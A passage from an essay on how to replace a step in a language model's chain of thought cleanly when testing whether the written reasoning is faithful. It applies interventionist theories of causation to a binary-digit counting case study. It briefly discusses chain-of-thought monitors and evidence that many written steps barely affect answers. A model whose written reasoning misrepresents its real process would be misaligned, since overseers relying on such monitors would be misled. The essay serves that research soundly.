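# What counts as a clean intervention on a natural-language reasoning step

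## Reasoning steps and why researchers replace them

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. On a mathematics problem, it typically contains a plan, some arithmetic, revisions and a result. Developers train "reasoning models" to write such text at length before they answer. Safety researchers are interested in it because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in automated monitors that search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

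The value of reading a model's reasoning depends on the text's faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by replacing one step of the reasoning, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes. But a sentence makes a claim, conveys some degree of confidence, may commit the model to a method, and has a style. Replacing the sentence can change all of these at once, so if the answer changes, the experimenter does not know which of them was responsible.

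A case study in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty on a small scale. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so multiplying five by four gives the tempting answer of 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and a number's leading zero is dropped, so the first digit contributes three bits and the other four contribute sixteen.

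The case study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model takes the tempting step in its ninth sentence and repeats the result three sentences later. It then raises the possibility that a leading zero affects the count, and converts the number to decimal. The decimal value, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 bits. The model flags the conflict with its earlier result of 20, rechecks its arithmetic at length, and ends with the right answer.

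### From tokens to steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The text also serves as the model's working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a late layer's results can get back to an early layer only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough sequence of dependent computations therefore has to pass through the text at some point. This is a good reason to think that some of the written reasoning matters on hard problems, but we can't infer from it which sentences matter, or whether the words have the same meaning for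 the model as for a reader.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question yields different reasoning and often different answers. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. A rollout is one complete continuation, sampled from a given point to the final answer. A hundred rollouts from the same point give a fair idea of how often the model does a particular thing, whereas a single rollout shows only that it can.

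A researcher running a replacement experiment needs to see the raw reasoning and restart the model partway through it. The large commercial services do not allow this. Anthropic shows users of its Claude models at most a summary of the reasoning, and according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, reasoning tokens are not visible through the company's API. This helps explain why most of these experiments use models whose weights anyone can download.

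A reasoning step is a unit of the text that an experimenter treats as replaceable. The model may not mark where steps begin and end, and *TRACES* (2026) reports that the literature has no agreed definition. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. Many others split the text at blank lines, which is simple but, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns, can break up a piece of code or a multi-line derivation. A third option is to have another language model split the text. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs that model to follow the reasoning model's own numbering or paragraphs where these exist, and otherwise to treat "one inferential move" as a step.

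The choice of unit affects the results. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted the pieces of many reasoning texts by the kind of mental process they express. Of the pieces between blank lines, 82.2 per cent held exactly one kind. On a sample of 100 texts, dividing at sentences instead raised the share of single-process pieces from 73.2 to 89.0 per cent, and the number of pieces per text from 112 to 182. Sentences look preferable for replacement experiments, because an experimenter who replaces a paragraph that both counts the digits and multiplies them could change both by accident. Even a sentence can hold more than one process, though, as the tempting step does with its premise (four bits per digit), multiplication and result.

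### Why a step's presence proves little

A model might have reached the same answer without a given reasoning step, even if the step reads like a reason for that answer. The model may have determined the answer before writing the step, it may do the relevant computation internally regardless of the text, or another step may supply the same information.

There is good evidence that the first of these happens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict the final answer from partial reasoning. They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could predict the answer long before a second language model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model both started near chance and improved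 more or less together, so the tested models seemed to be using the written reasoning to reach their answers.

However, a successful probe may have detected the next word rather than a settled decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed models just before they named a wrong candidate while reasoning. In one small model, a probe could identify the upcoming candidate 97 per cent of the time, but the eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 19 per cent. With a different model, task and probe, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate.

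In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) intervened on the text itself by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, making the model answer, and recording its confidence. Typically, a single sentence raised the model's confidence in its final answer to nearly full, well before the reasoning ended. In one Google model, this happened after only 13 to 23 per cent of the text. They describe the remaining text as having little to no influence, but their own stress test suggests a slightly weaker claim. When they altered half of the numbers in the later text of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the answer stayed the same in only 72 per cent of runs.

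Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measure how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They change the numbers in a step by small random amounts, ask the model to answer immediately, and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed, to test whether the step can produce the answer without them. The score is the average size of the two effects. For Kimi-K2.6, a very large open-weight model, over 30 per cent of steps on a standard set of mathematics problems score 0.005 or less, which means an average change of at most half a percentage point. Many sentences that look like reasoning evidently have very little effect on the answer, at least under this kind of edit and this way of asking for the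 answer.

### The replacement experiment

In the basic experiment, a researcher picks one step in a finished chain of thought and replaces it with a new one. The prefix, meaning the question and all the reasoning before that step, stays unchanged. The researcher discards everything after the old step, since the model wrote that text in response to it, and samples many rollouts from the new step onwards. For comparison, the researcher samples a second set of rollouts from the original step. The original answer alone is not enough, because the model might have answered differently on another run even with nothing changed.

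von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did something very close to this on a large scale. They interrupted nine models at five points in their own reasoning, mostly altered only the latest step, discarded what followed, and sampled eight continuations each time. The alterations included strings of random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and false mathematical facts. The models still reached the right answer most of the time. Whether that means that the altered steps did not matter, or that the models saw the damage and worked around it, is a question that the final answers cannot settle by themselves.

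"Replacing" a step covers several operations, and they answer different questions.

In one version of deletion, the researcher removes a step and keeps the later text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which models could often recover the correct answer from the remaining steps. In the bits problem, for example, if an experimenter deletes the tempting multiplication, the total of 20 still appears three sentences later.

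In editing, a person, a program or another model writes the new step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 when they inserted mistakes into chains of thought. Editing gives researchers the most control over the content and lets them compare the effects of two particular sentences. But the new sentence may be one the model would hardly ever write at that point.

With resampling, the researcher cuts the text just before the step and lets the model write a new one. The new step fits its context, but the researcher no longer chooses its content, and it often restates the old step. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the rollouts in which the new sentence differs enough from the old one. Even then, the removed idea can return later in the reasoning, as *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Unlike editing, resampling compares a sentence with the whole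 mixture of alternatives the model might have written in its place.

The researcher must also decide how to get from the new step to an answer. They can force an answer by appending a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recording what the model writes next. This takes little compute and leaves the model no room to correct the new step in writing. Alternatively, they can let the model continue freely until it finishes, so that the measured effect includes whatever the new step leads the model to write.

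Letting a model continue freely and forcing it to answer at once can give very different measures of a step's importance. In the bits problem, the sentence that contributes most to the right answer is the plan to convert to decimal. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue freely, its accuracy rose sharply once that sentence was in place. Forced answers did not show this effect, because the plan has not yet produced a number and a model that must answer at once has little to use except the 20 already written. The same limitation applies to the low scores that Zhao and colleagues report, since a forced answer leaves out anything a step contributes through later steps.

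Free continuation has its own problems, including chance and the limit on how much the model may write. If the true success rate is one half, three or more of four rollouts will succeed 31 per cent of the time, as Bulut (2026) calculates in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. A hundred rollouts reduce the standard error of a percentage to five points or less. Bulut also found that a small model's success rate suddenly jumped at points in its reasoning where the remaining work began to fit within the 1,024-token limit for continuations, rather than where the model had a decisive insight. When the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. For the same reason, a replacement could look harmful merely because it makes the model more long-winded.

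### Comparing two sets of answers

The experiment ends with two distributions of answers, one from the rollouts after the new step and one from the rollouts after the original. Researchers could compare accuracy, but this overlooks shifts from one wrong answer to another. Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes every answer into account. Let P(a) be the share of rollouts that give answer a after the new step, and Q(a) the share after the original step. Then

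D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all the answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are two possible answers. After the new step the rollouts divide evenly, so P is (0.5, 0.5); after the original step they divided (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.5 × (−0.470) + 0.5 × 0.916 ≈ 0.22 nats.

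The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives 0.19. If an answer turns up after the new step but never after the original, the divergence is infinite, so researchers need to smooth the counts. Chance alone also produces a positive value. Two samples of 100 rollouts from the same even split differ by about 0.01 nats on average.

The divergence also doesn't show which way the answers moved. If one replacement turns an even split into 80 to 20 in favour of the right answer, and another does the same in favour of the wrong answer, both score 0.19. When there are only two possible outcomes, a plain difference in percentages keeps the direction, and Macar and colleagues use one for a model's yes-or-no decisions about job applicants. More fundamentally, the divergence measures how far the answers moved but doesn't show which feature of the new step moved them.

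### Four replacements for one step

In simplified wording, the tempting step in the bits problem is "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits." Here are four sentences, made up for illustration, that an experimenter might put in its place:

- **The rewording:** "Each of the five digits takes four bits, so the total is 20."
- **The changed number:** "Five digits at four bits each give 19 bits."
- **The doubt:** "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits, unless the first digit starts with a zero."
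- **The decimal plan:** "Let me convert the number to decimal first and then see how many bits it needs."

The first replacement keeps the claim but changes the wording. The second changes only one number, to one that is the correct answer to the problem but not to five times four. In the third, the model still arrives at 20, but with less confidence, and it has a hint about where the mistake lies. The fourth contains no total and leads the model towards 419,430.

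Any of the last three might raise the share of rollouts that end in 19, conceivably by the same amount. To test whether the model's answer depends on the claim that the number has 20 bits, the experimenter needs a sentence that changes that claim and nothing else that could affect the answer.

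## What theories of causation require of a manipulation

Philosophers and statisticians have spent decades working out what it takes to change one thing in an experiment without changing anything else that could affect the outcome. The most developed answer is the interventionist theory of causation that the philosopher of science James Woodward set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to this theory, a variable X, such as the dose of a drug, causes a variable Y, such as whether the patient recovers, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values.

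Other philosophers had already thought of causes as ways to change their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a theory by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, in which A causes B if a free agent could use A as an effective means of bringing about B. The agent's freedom isn't enough, because a free act can still depend on something else that causes B. Low atmospheric pressure, for example, lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, but the reading doesn't cause the storms. If an experimenter checks the pressure and freely sets the dial to match, the dial still predicts storms. Woodward's definition of an intervention therefore doesn't mention people. Even a natural event can qualify if it has the right causes and effects.

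Seeing a value and setting it can lead to very different predictions. Take some made-up numbers. The pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, storms follow on 60 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others, and the barometer is always right. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.6. Now suppose someone pushes the dial down on days picked at random. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable in this way:

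P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

Storms also have a probability of 0.25 when nobody touches the dial. Setting the dial does not change this probability, so the reading does not cause storms.

### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward defines an intervention by means of a further variable, I, which stands for whatever someone or something does to X. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, reproduces the definition in full. A directed path is a chain of variables in which each one causes the next. To count as an intervention variable for X with respect to Y, I must meet four conditions, and meeting them is enough:

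1. I causes X.
2. I can override X's other causes. At certain values of I, X stops depending on them and depends on I alone.
3. Any directed path from I to Y goes through X. I does not cause Y directly, and it causes no other cause of Y, except for variables that lie between X and Y, or that lie between I and X and affect Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y along a directed path that bypasses X.

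An intervention takes place when I takes a value that makes X take some definite value.

The conditions are easier to understand through cases that violate them. If a doctor hands out tablets and the patients don't take them, the doctor has not changed their intake of the drug, so condition 1 fails. The cases for the other three come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an experiment on the effects of income, researchers give people random sums on top of what they already earn. The recipients' total income still depends partly on their wages, so condition 2 fails. A patient who takes a useless drug may recover through the placebo effect, which bypasses the drug's chemistry, so condition 3 fails. Condition 4 fails when the experimenter checks the pressure before setting the barometer.

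Some of these failures are more serious than others. The income experiment can still give a reliable answer, because the extra sums are random and so unrelated to wages or anything else that matters. Statisticians call this a soft intervention and use it routinely. Violating condition 3 or 4 is worse, because Y may then change even if X has no effect on it.

All four conditions use causal notions, so someone with no causal concepts couldn't learn what causation is from the theory. This isn't a vicious circle, because an experimenter can check whether I meets the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. But the experimenter does need to know a good deal about Y's other causes. For example, someone who had never heard of the placebo effect would have no reason to doubt the drug trial.

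The definition also ties every intervention to a particular outcome, so a manipulation of X can be clean for one outcome and not for another. Giving people a sugar-coated drug, for example, might be a good intervention for studying blood pressure but a poor one for studying tooth decay.

In Woodward's theory, a "possible" intervention need not be one that people can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to move the moon without also disturbing the tides by some other route. Woodward answers that it is enough that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's position changed.

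### When a cause appears to make no difference

An intervention on X can leave Y unchanged even when X is a cause of Y. Suppose X affects Y directly and also through an intermediate variable Z:

Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ

Raising X by one unit changes Y by a + bc. If a happens to equal −bc, the two effects cancel and X has no total effect on Y. X still has a direct effect on Y, which would show up if someone changed X while holding Z fixed.

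Woodward's full definition allows for this. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while every variable outside that chain stays fixed.

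Geneticists use the same reasoning to deal with backup genes. Some genes have a backup that becomes active only when they fail, so switching off the main gene alone leaves the trait unchanged and would suggest that the gene does nothing. A geneticist who suspects this switches off the backup, keeps it off, and then varies the main gene.

### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes other causes of the outcome by a route that doesn't pass through its target. This violates condition 3, and the placebo effect is one example. Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, discusses another, which goes back to Woodward and Pearl. A doctor injects vitamin E into a baby in an incubator who is at risk of an eye disease. Giving the injection requires opening the incubator, which changes the air pressure and lets out oxygen, and both affect the baby's health. If the baby's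 health changes, the vitamin may not have caused the change.

One remedy is to cancel the side effect. A second experimenter could raise the pressure and oxygen level in the room just as the first opens the incubator. This also breaks Woodward's rules, because the two experimenters must coordinate, so their actions are not independent. Friend argues that the experiment is legitimate and that the rules should change. On Friend's version, a side route is allowed as long as something along it keeps its value and only the route through the target carries a change to the outcome. This seems right to me as a description of good laboratory practice, where people constantly compensate for disturbances they can't avoid causing.

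*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) suggests another remedy for cases of this kind, which is to measure the side effect separately and subtract it. Doctors could open some incubators without injecting anything and see how those babies fare. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up. If vitamin E does more good when oxygen is low, the difference between the two groups will overstate what the vitamin would do in a closed incubator.

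### Ambiguous manipulations

An experimenter can also go wrong without disturbing anything outside the target. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the problem in a 2004 paper, *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, and Dong retells their main example. Total cholesterol consists mainly of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Suppose a trial uses diet to keep one group's total cholesterol high and another's at a medium level, and the medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. This would not show that lowering total cholesterol by that amount lowers the risk by 20 per cent, because a person can reach the same medium level with a lot of LDL and little HDL, or with moderate amounts of both.

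Some invented figures show how bad this can get. Say that each unit of LDL removed lowers a person's risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each unit of HDL removed raises it by 0.2. A treatment lowers total cholesterol by 30 units, and a share p of the drop comes from LDL. The change in risk, in percentage points, is

−0.1 × 30p + 0.2 × 30(1 − p) = 6 − 9p

"Lower total cholesterol by 30" is an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that people can carry it out in several ways with different effects. If the whole drop comes from LDL, the risk falls by three points. If it all comes from HDL, the risk rises by six. If two thirds comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, the trial finds no effect.

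A bigger or better randomised trial would not resolve the ambiguity, because it does not come from chance or from confounding (a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome). Holding LDL constant would not resolve it either, because any change in the total would then be a change in HDL, and the trial would measure the effect of HDL. The sensible course is to replace total cholesterol with its two components in the analysis.

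Dong points out that a variable's effect can also depend on its surroundings. For example, whether a pill relieves a headache depends on who takes it. If a treatment helps half of a population and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero, which is misleading. Such variation is nearly universal outside physics, and researchers can often manage it by studying similar cases together or restricting their claims to normal conditions.

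Coarse variables also have advantages. Total cholesterol is easier to measure than its parts, and a claim about it covers more cases. Whether the ambiguity is tolerable depends on how much the effects of the different versions differ and on what the researcher wants to know.

### The dispute over well-defined interventions

Epidemiologists have argued for years about which variables are fit for causal questions. The statistician Paul Holland took the strictest position, that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. His rule allows drugs and diets but excludes a person's race or obesity, because nobody can change those attributes without changing other things about the person.

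Miguel Hernán, Sarah Taubman and Tyler VanderWeele have defended a less restrictive requirement, known as consistency. There may be several versions of a treatment, that is, several ways of setting X to the value x. As Dong presents their view, the intervention is well defined only if all the versions lead to (nearly) the same probability distribution for Y. For any two versions j and k,

P(Y | X set to x by j) ≈ P(Y | X set to x by k)

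In a 2008 paper, Hernán and Taubman applied this requirement to the question of whether obesity shortens life. They compare two hypothetical trials that reduce obesity by the same amount, one through exercise and the other through diet. They expect lower mortality in the exercise trial because exercise also improves health in ways unrelated to weight. Interventions on obesity therefore fail the requirement, and Hernán and Taubman recommend that people who want to inform policy study lifestyle behaviours instead.

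Pearl replied in 2018 that the effect of obesity is the effect of an ideal change in obesity alone. Real interventions may be too imprecise to change only obesity, but we can't infer anything about the effect itself from that.

Dong largely agrees with Pearl but thinks that he underestimates the difficulties. On Dong's own proposal, an intervention on X is well defined for a given study if and only if

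- the effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions on X, and
- the researcher can identify that effect from the actual intervention in a reasonably unambiguous way, either directly or by some indirect method.

Total cholesterol fails the first part because even an ideal intervention on it has no single effect on heart disease. The vitamin E injection seems to pass the first part, and it passes the second if the doctors can cancel or subtract the effect of opening the incubator.

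This exposes a weakness in the argument about obesity. When two versions of a treatment give different results, the target itself may have no single effect, or one of the versions may be fat-handed. In Hernán and Taubman's example, exercise is fat-handed because its extra benefit reaches mortality by a route that bypasses obesity, so the example doesn't show that obesity has no definite effect of its own. To find that out, researchers would have to study how excess fat tissue causes disease. Dong concedes that interventions on obesity are ill defined if nobody can separate the effect of obesity from the side effects in practice.

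An effect can also be indeterminate because people disagree about what X is. Dong's example is race. Some researchers think upbringing is part of what race is and others don't, so they would disagree about what an ideal intervention on race must change. More data can't settle that disagreement. Dong concludes that researchers should avoid using race as a cause unless they can first make the concept more precise.

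Dong's distinction between the two sources of inconsistency is correct, and it is useful because they call for different remedies. But the proposal is hard to apply. Its first part depends on what would happen under interventions that may be impossible to carry out, and words such as "sufficiently" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement, as Dong admits. The consistency requirement does suggest a practical check, which is to change X in two different ways and compare the results. Different results show that something is wrong, but matching results give only limited reassurance. In the incubator case, two brands of vitamin E could have identical effects because giving either of them means opening the door.

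### Modularity

Pearl's account of intervention also requires modularity, the assumption that one mechanism in a causal system can be changed while the rest work as before. He represents the system as a set of equations, one for each variable, and treats each equation as a separate mechanism. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

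Without this assumption, it would be hard to say how one causal structure differs from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two systems that observation alone cannot distinguish.

​ Let X be a shop's advertising, Y the number of visitors and Z the sales, and let U and V stand for everything else that affects visitors and sales:

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

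Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V)

Both equations for Z fit observations of the shop equally well, but they give different predictions for an intervention on the number of visitors. Suppose that a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, and that the owner brings in one extra visitor without any extra advertising. Under the original equation, sales rise by 3. Under the substituted equation, in which sales depend directly on advertising alone, they don't change.

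The prediction of 3 holds only if the shop still turns visitors into sales in its usual way. Suppose the owner fills the shop by hiring a crowd, and the sales staff notice and stop making an effort. The number of visitors is what the owner wanted, but the equation for sales has changed. The experiment now shows how the staff respond to a hired crowd, and the owner learns little about how much ordinary visitors add to sales.

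This differs from the usual fat-handed case, in which another cause changes its value while the mechanisms stay the same. But the distinction is not sharp. If the owner adds the staff's effort to the model as a variable, the hired crowd becomes a fat-handed intervention that both raises visitor numbers and lowers effort. The owner could then try to measure effort and correct for it.

Woodward's four conditions do not mention the mechanism that leads from X to Y. He wants to use interventions to define what it is for X to cause Y, and a definition that already referred to that mechanism would risk being circular. An experimenter is not defining causation and should check modularity as well, since it can fail, and generally does according to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's 2001 paper *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail*.

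### Baumgartner's objection

Michael Baumgartner's objection concerns side changes that are unavoidable even in principle, unlike those in the examples so far, which a more skilful experimenter might avoid.

Some properties supervene on others, meaning the higher-level property cannot change unless its lower-level base changes too. Total cholesterol supervenes on the amounts of LDL and HDL, and the meaning of a sentence arguably supervenes on its wording and context. The philosophical debate is mostly about minds. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on brain states, are not identical to them, and still cause bodily movements.

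Let M be a mental state, P the brain state on which it supervenes, and P\* a later physical event, such as the movement of an arm. Baumgartner argues from three premises:

1. M causes P\* only if there is a possible intervention on M with respect to P\* that changes P\* while all variables off the path from M to P\* stay fixed. This is Woodward's definition.
2. M supervenes on P and is not identical to P.
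3. P causes P\*.

Supervenience is not a causal relation, so M and P do not cause each other. Given premise 3, P therefore causes P\* by a path that bypasses M. Woodward's condition 4 then requires an intervention on M to be statistically independent of P. But premise 2 implies that every change in M comes with a change in P, so whatever changes M must be correlated with P. No intervention on M with respect to P\* is therefore possible, and by premise 1, M does not cause P\*. Premise 2 also makes it impossible to change M while holding P fixed.

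In Baumgartner's example, a man called Shamus believes that speculative assets promise high profits and reaches for the phone to call his investment banker. Someone tells him about the credit crunch, and his arm relaxes. The news changes his belief, but it also changes the state of his brain, which is another cause of the movement, so it doesn't meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the belief.

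Older arguments for the same conclusion, such as Jaegwon Kim's, assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause and that events rarely have two independent sufficient causes. Baumgartner's argument requires neither assumption and works as long as the brain state makes some difference to the movement.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is so broad that it would apply to total cholesterol even if LDL and HDL had exactly the same effect on the heart. In that case there would be no ambiguity, and a doctor could predict a patient's risk perfectly well from the total. A definition that still denies the total is a cause looks too strict.

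### Woodward's reply and what it costs

In a 2008 paper on the older exclusion arguments, written before Baumgartner published this objection, Woodward said that a causal claim is ill defined if the intervention it requires is impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. Baumgartner notes in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that this departs from the 2003 theory, on which such a claim is false. Woodward's 2008 position also does little to help people who believe that mental states cause movements, since they want the claim to be true.

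Woodward (2011) later replied directly to the critics in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, arguing that they are mistaken about what should be held fixed. An experimenter should control for other causes that could vary independently of the target. The base of a higher-level property can't vary independently of that property, so Woodward exempts it from this requirement.

Baumgartner and Gebharter spell out the changes this requires in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. Condition 3 now allows a path from I to Y to go through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience. Condition 4 makes a matching exception, and the definition of a cause no longer requires holding such variables fixed. Telling Shamus about the credit crunch then counts as an intervention on his belief, and the belief counts as a cause of his reaching for the phone.

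The exemption creates a problem for wholes and their parts. A mimosa folds its leaves when touched, and the folding consists partly in the release of potassium ions in certain cells. Most philosophers who write about mechanisms deny that the folding causes the release, since the release is part of the folding. But under the revised conditions, touching the plant is an intervention on the folding that also changes the release, and blocking the release is an intervention that changes the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that each therefore counts as a cause of the other. They propose to avoid this by requiring that a cause change strictly earlier than its effect.

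Friend raises a problem that matters more to experimenters. If related variables are exempt from control, a single manipulation can count as an intervention on both of them, and their effects cannot be told apart. For example, the reading on a speed gun pointed at an approaching car depends on the car's velocity and not on its position, but a driver who presses the accelerator changes both. Friend supposes, for the sake of argument, that the exemption extends to variables related in this way. Pressing the accelerator then counts as an intervention on position as well, and because the reading changes, the theory wrongly implies that position is a cause of the reading.

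In the car example, the driver can solve the problem by starting further back and driving faster, to reach the same point at a higher speed. Position and velocity are closely connected, but a coordinated pair of changes can still hold one fixed while varying the other. Friend accepts that this won't work for Baumgartner's cases, because a higher-level property cannot change while its whole base stays the same.

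The exemption also makes the effect of total cholesterol ambiguous again, because lowering LDL alone and lowering HDL alone both count as legitimate interventions on the total. In the invented example above, the first reduces the risk by three points and the second raises it by six. Woodward's reply therefore allows a higher-level property to be a cause, but it does not guarantee that a particular experiment has measured the effect of that property rather than the effect of the base the experimenter used to change it.

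Experimenters can reduce this problem by varying the base. They can set the higher-level property to the same new value in several ways and check whether the outcome is the same each time. They can also change the base while holding the higher-level property constant, for instance by trading LDL for HDL at the same total, and check whether the outcome stays the same. Total cholesterol would fail both tests.

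## A step's content and its wording

A reasoning step's claim depends on its words much as total cholesterol depends on LDL and HDL. A replacement experiment keeps the prefix fixed, and the same sentence after the same prefix means the same thing, so changing the step's claim requires changing its words. Editing something earlier, such as the noun that "it" refers to, could change what the sentence means, but that would alter the prefix. Different words can make the same claim. For example, "Each of the five digits takes four bits, so the total is 20" makes the same claim as the tempting step.

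Baumgartner's objection therefore applies to text, with the claim in place of the mental state and the words in place of the brain state. On the strict reading of Woodward's definition, no claim in a chain of thought could cause an answer.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the objection and then look for a way around it. They suggest that a brain state might fix a mental state only with some probability, which would make it possible to vary one without the other. This does not help much with text, because once a researcher has a rule for sorting sentences by what they claim, a sentence's words and prefix fully determine its category.

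Woodward's exemption for the base of a higher-level property, which he defends again in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), is more useful here. Under it, changing the characters "20" to "19" is how one changes the claim. But the exemption covers only the changes in wording that the new claim requires. If the new sentence is also twice as long and expresses less certainty, those are further changes that the experimenter has to account for.

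Independent fixability helps to tell the two apart. As Gebharter and Sekatskaya state this condition, a set of variables meets it if possible interventions can bring about every combination of their values. A sentence's total and its length meet the condition, because a sentence can be short or long whether it gives 20 or 19. A difference in length is therefore an avoidable side change. The total and the exact string of words do not meet the condition, so a difference in the string is part of the change.

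Some awkward cases fall in between. "Five digits at four bits each give 19 bits" keeps the premises of the tempting step and changes the total, which makes the multiplication false. The experimenter could keep the arithmetic true by writing "Four digits at four bits and one at three give 19 bits", but that changes a premise. An experimenter who changes the total therefore has to give up either the original premises or the correct arithmetic, or else leave the calculation out of both sentences.

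### What one sentence carries

The tempting step, "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits", has only nine words, but a replacement could differ from it in many ways.

The most obvious part of a step's content is its proposition, for example that a number has 20 bits because it has five digits of four bits each. The numbers in the proposition should be considered separately, because a model might copy "20" into its answer without using the reasoning that produced it. Editing the number would then change the answer, and a reader could easily conclude that the model had followed the argument.

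The step also has a role, which is to perform a calculation. "Let me multiply the number of digits by four" only plans the same calculation and leaves it for the next sentence, while "Is it really four bits for every digit?" questions it. Expressed confidence is separate from role. "That should give about 20 bits, I think" has the same role and number as the original, but it sounds less certain and invites more checking.

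A step's implications for later steps are easier to overlook. In the case study by Bogdan and colleagues, the total of 20 bits conflicted with the later conversion to decimal, and this conflict led the model to check its work. A total of 19 would have matched the conversion, so an experimenter who changes 20 to 19 supplies the right answer and also removes the conflict that would have revealed the error.

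A step's length, style and position can affect the answer, even though they are not part of its content in the ordinary sense. A longer step uses more of any token limit. A step in polished textbook prose may stand out among a model's informal notes. A total stated just before a forced answer may influence it more than the same total stated twenty sentences earlier.

### Three ways to deny that the answer is 20

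Suppose an experimenter decides to replace the tempting step with one that denies that the answer is 20. Any of these sentences would carry out the decision:

- "The number has 19 bits."
- "The number does not have 20 bits."
- "The number may not have 20 bits."

The sentence with 19 gives the model an answer. "Does not have 20 bits" rules out one answer and leaves the model to find another. "May not have 20 bits" rules out nothing and still presents 20 as a candidate. A model that must answer immediately might copy it.

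In an invented example, 50 per cent of the rollouts from the original step end in 19, and the share is 90, 70 and 50 per cent for the three replacements. Denying that the answer is 20 would then raise the share by 40 percentage points, by 20 or not at all, depending on the sentence. "The number has 21 bits" is also a denial, and it could well lower the share. "Deny that the answer is 20" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like an instruction to lower total cholesterol by 30 units.

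More rollouts would not help, because the problem is with the causal claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what would happen if someone set a variable to a value is most naturally read as covering all such interventions in the relevant circumstances. In its example, Y equals 3 if and only if X equals 1.5, so it is false that Y would be 3 if X were between 1 and 3, even if X is currently 1.5. Likewise, a single successful denial can't support a claim about denials in general.

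The experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower target. An experimenter studying the stated total would compare "The number has 20 bits" with "The number has 19 bits", while one studying confidence would compare "The number has 20 bits" with "The number probably has 20 bits". These are separate experiments, and there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

### Texts as treatments

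Political scientists have the same problem when they test how an advertisement or a speech affects people. They usually want to know the effect of some feature of the text, such as whether an advertisement attacks an opponent, rather than the effect of the exact wording. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a feature a latent treatment, which a researcher can change only by changing the text.

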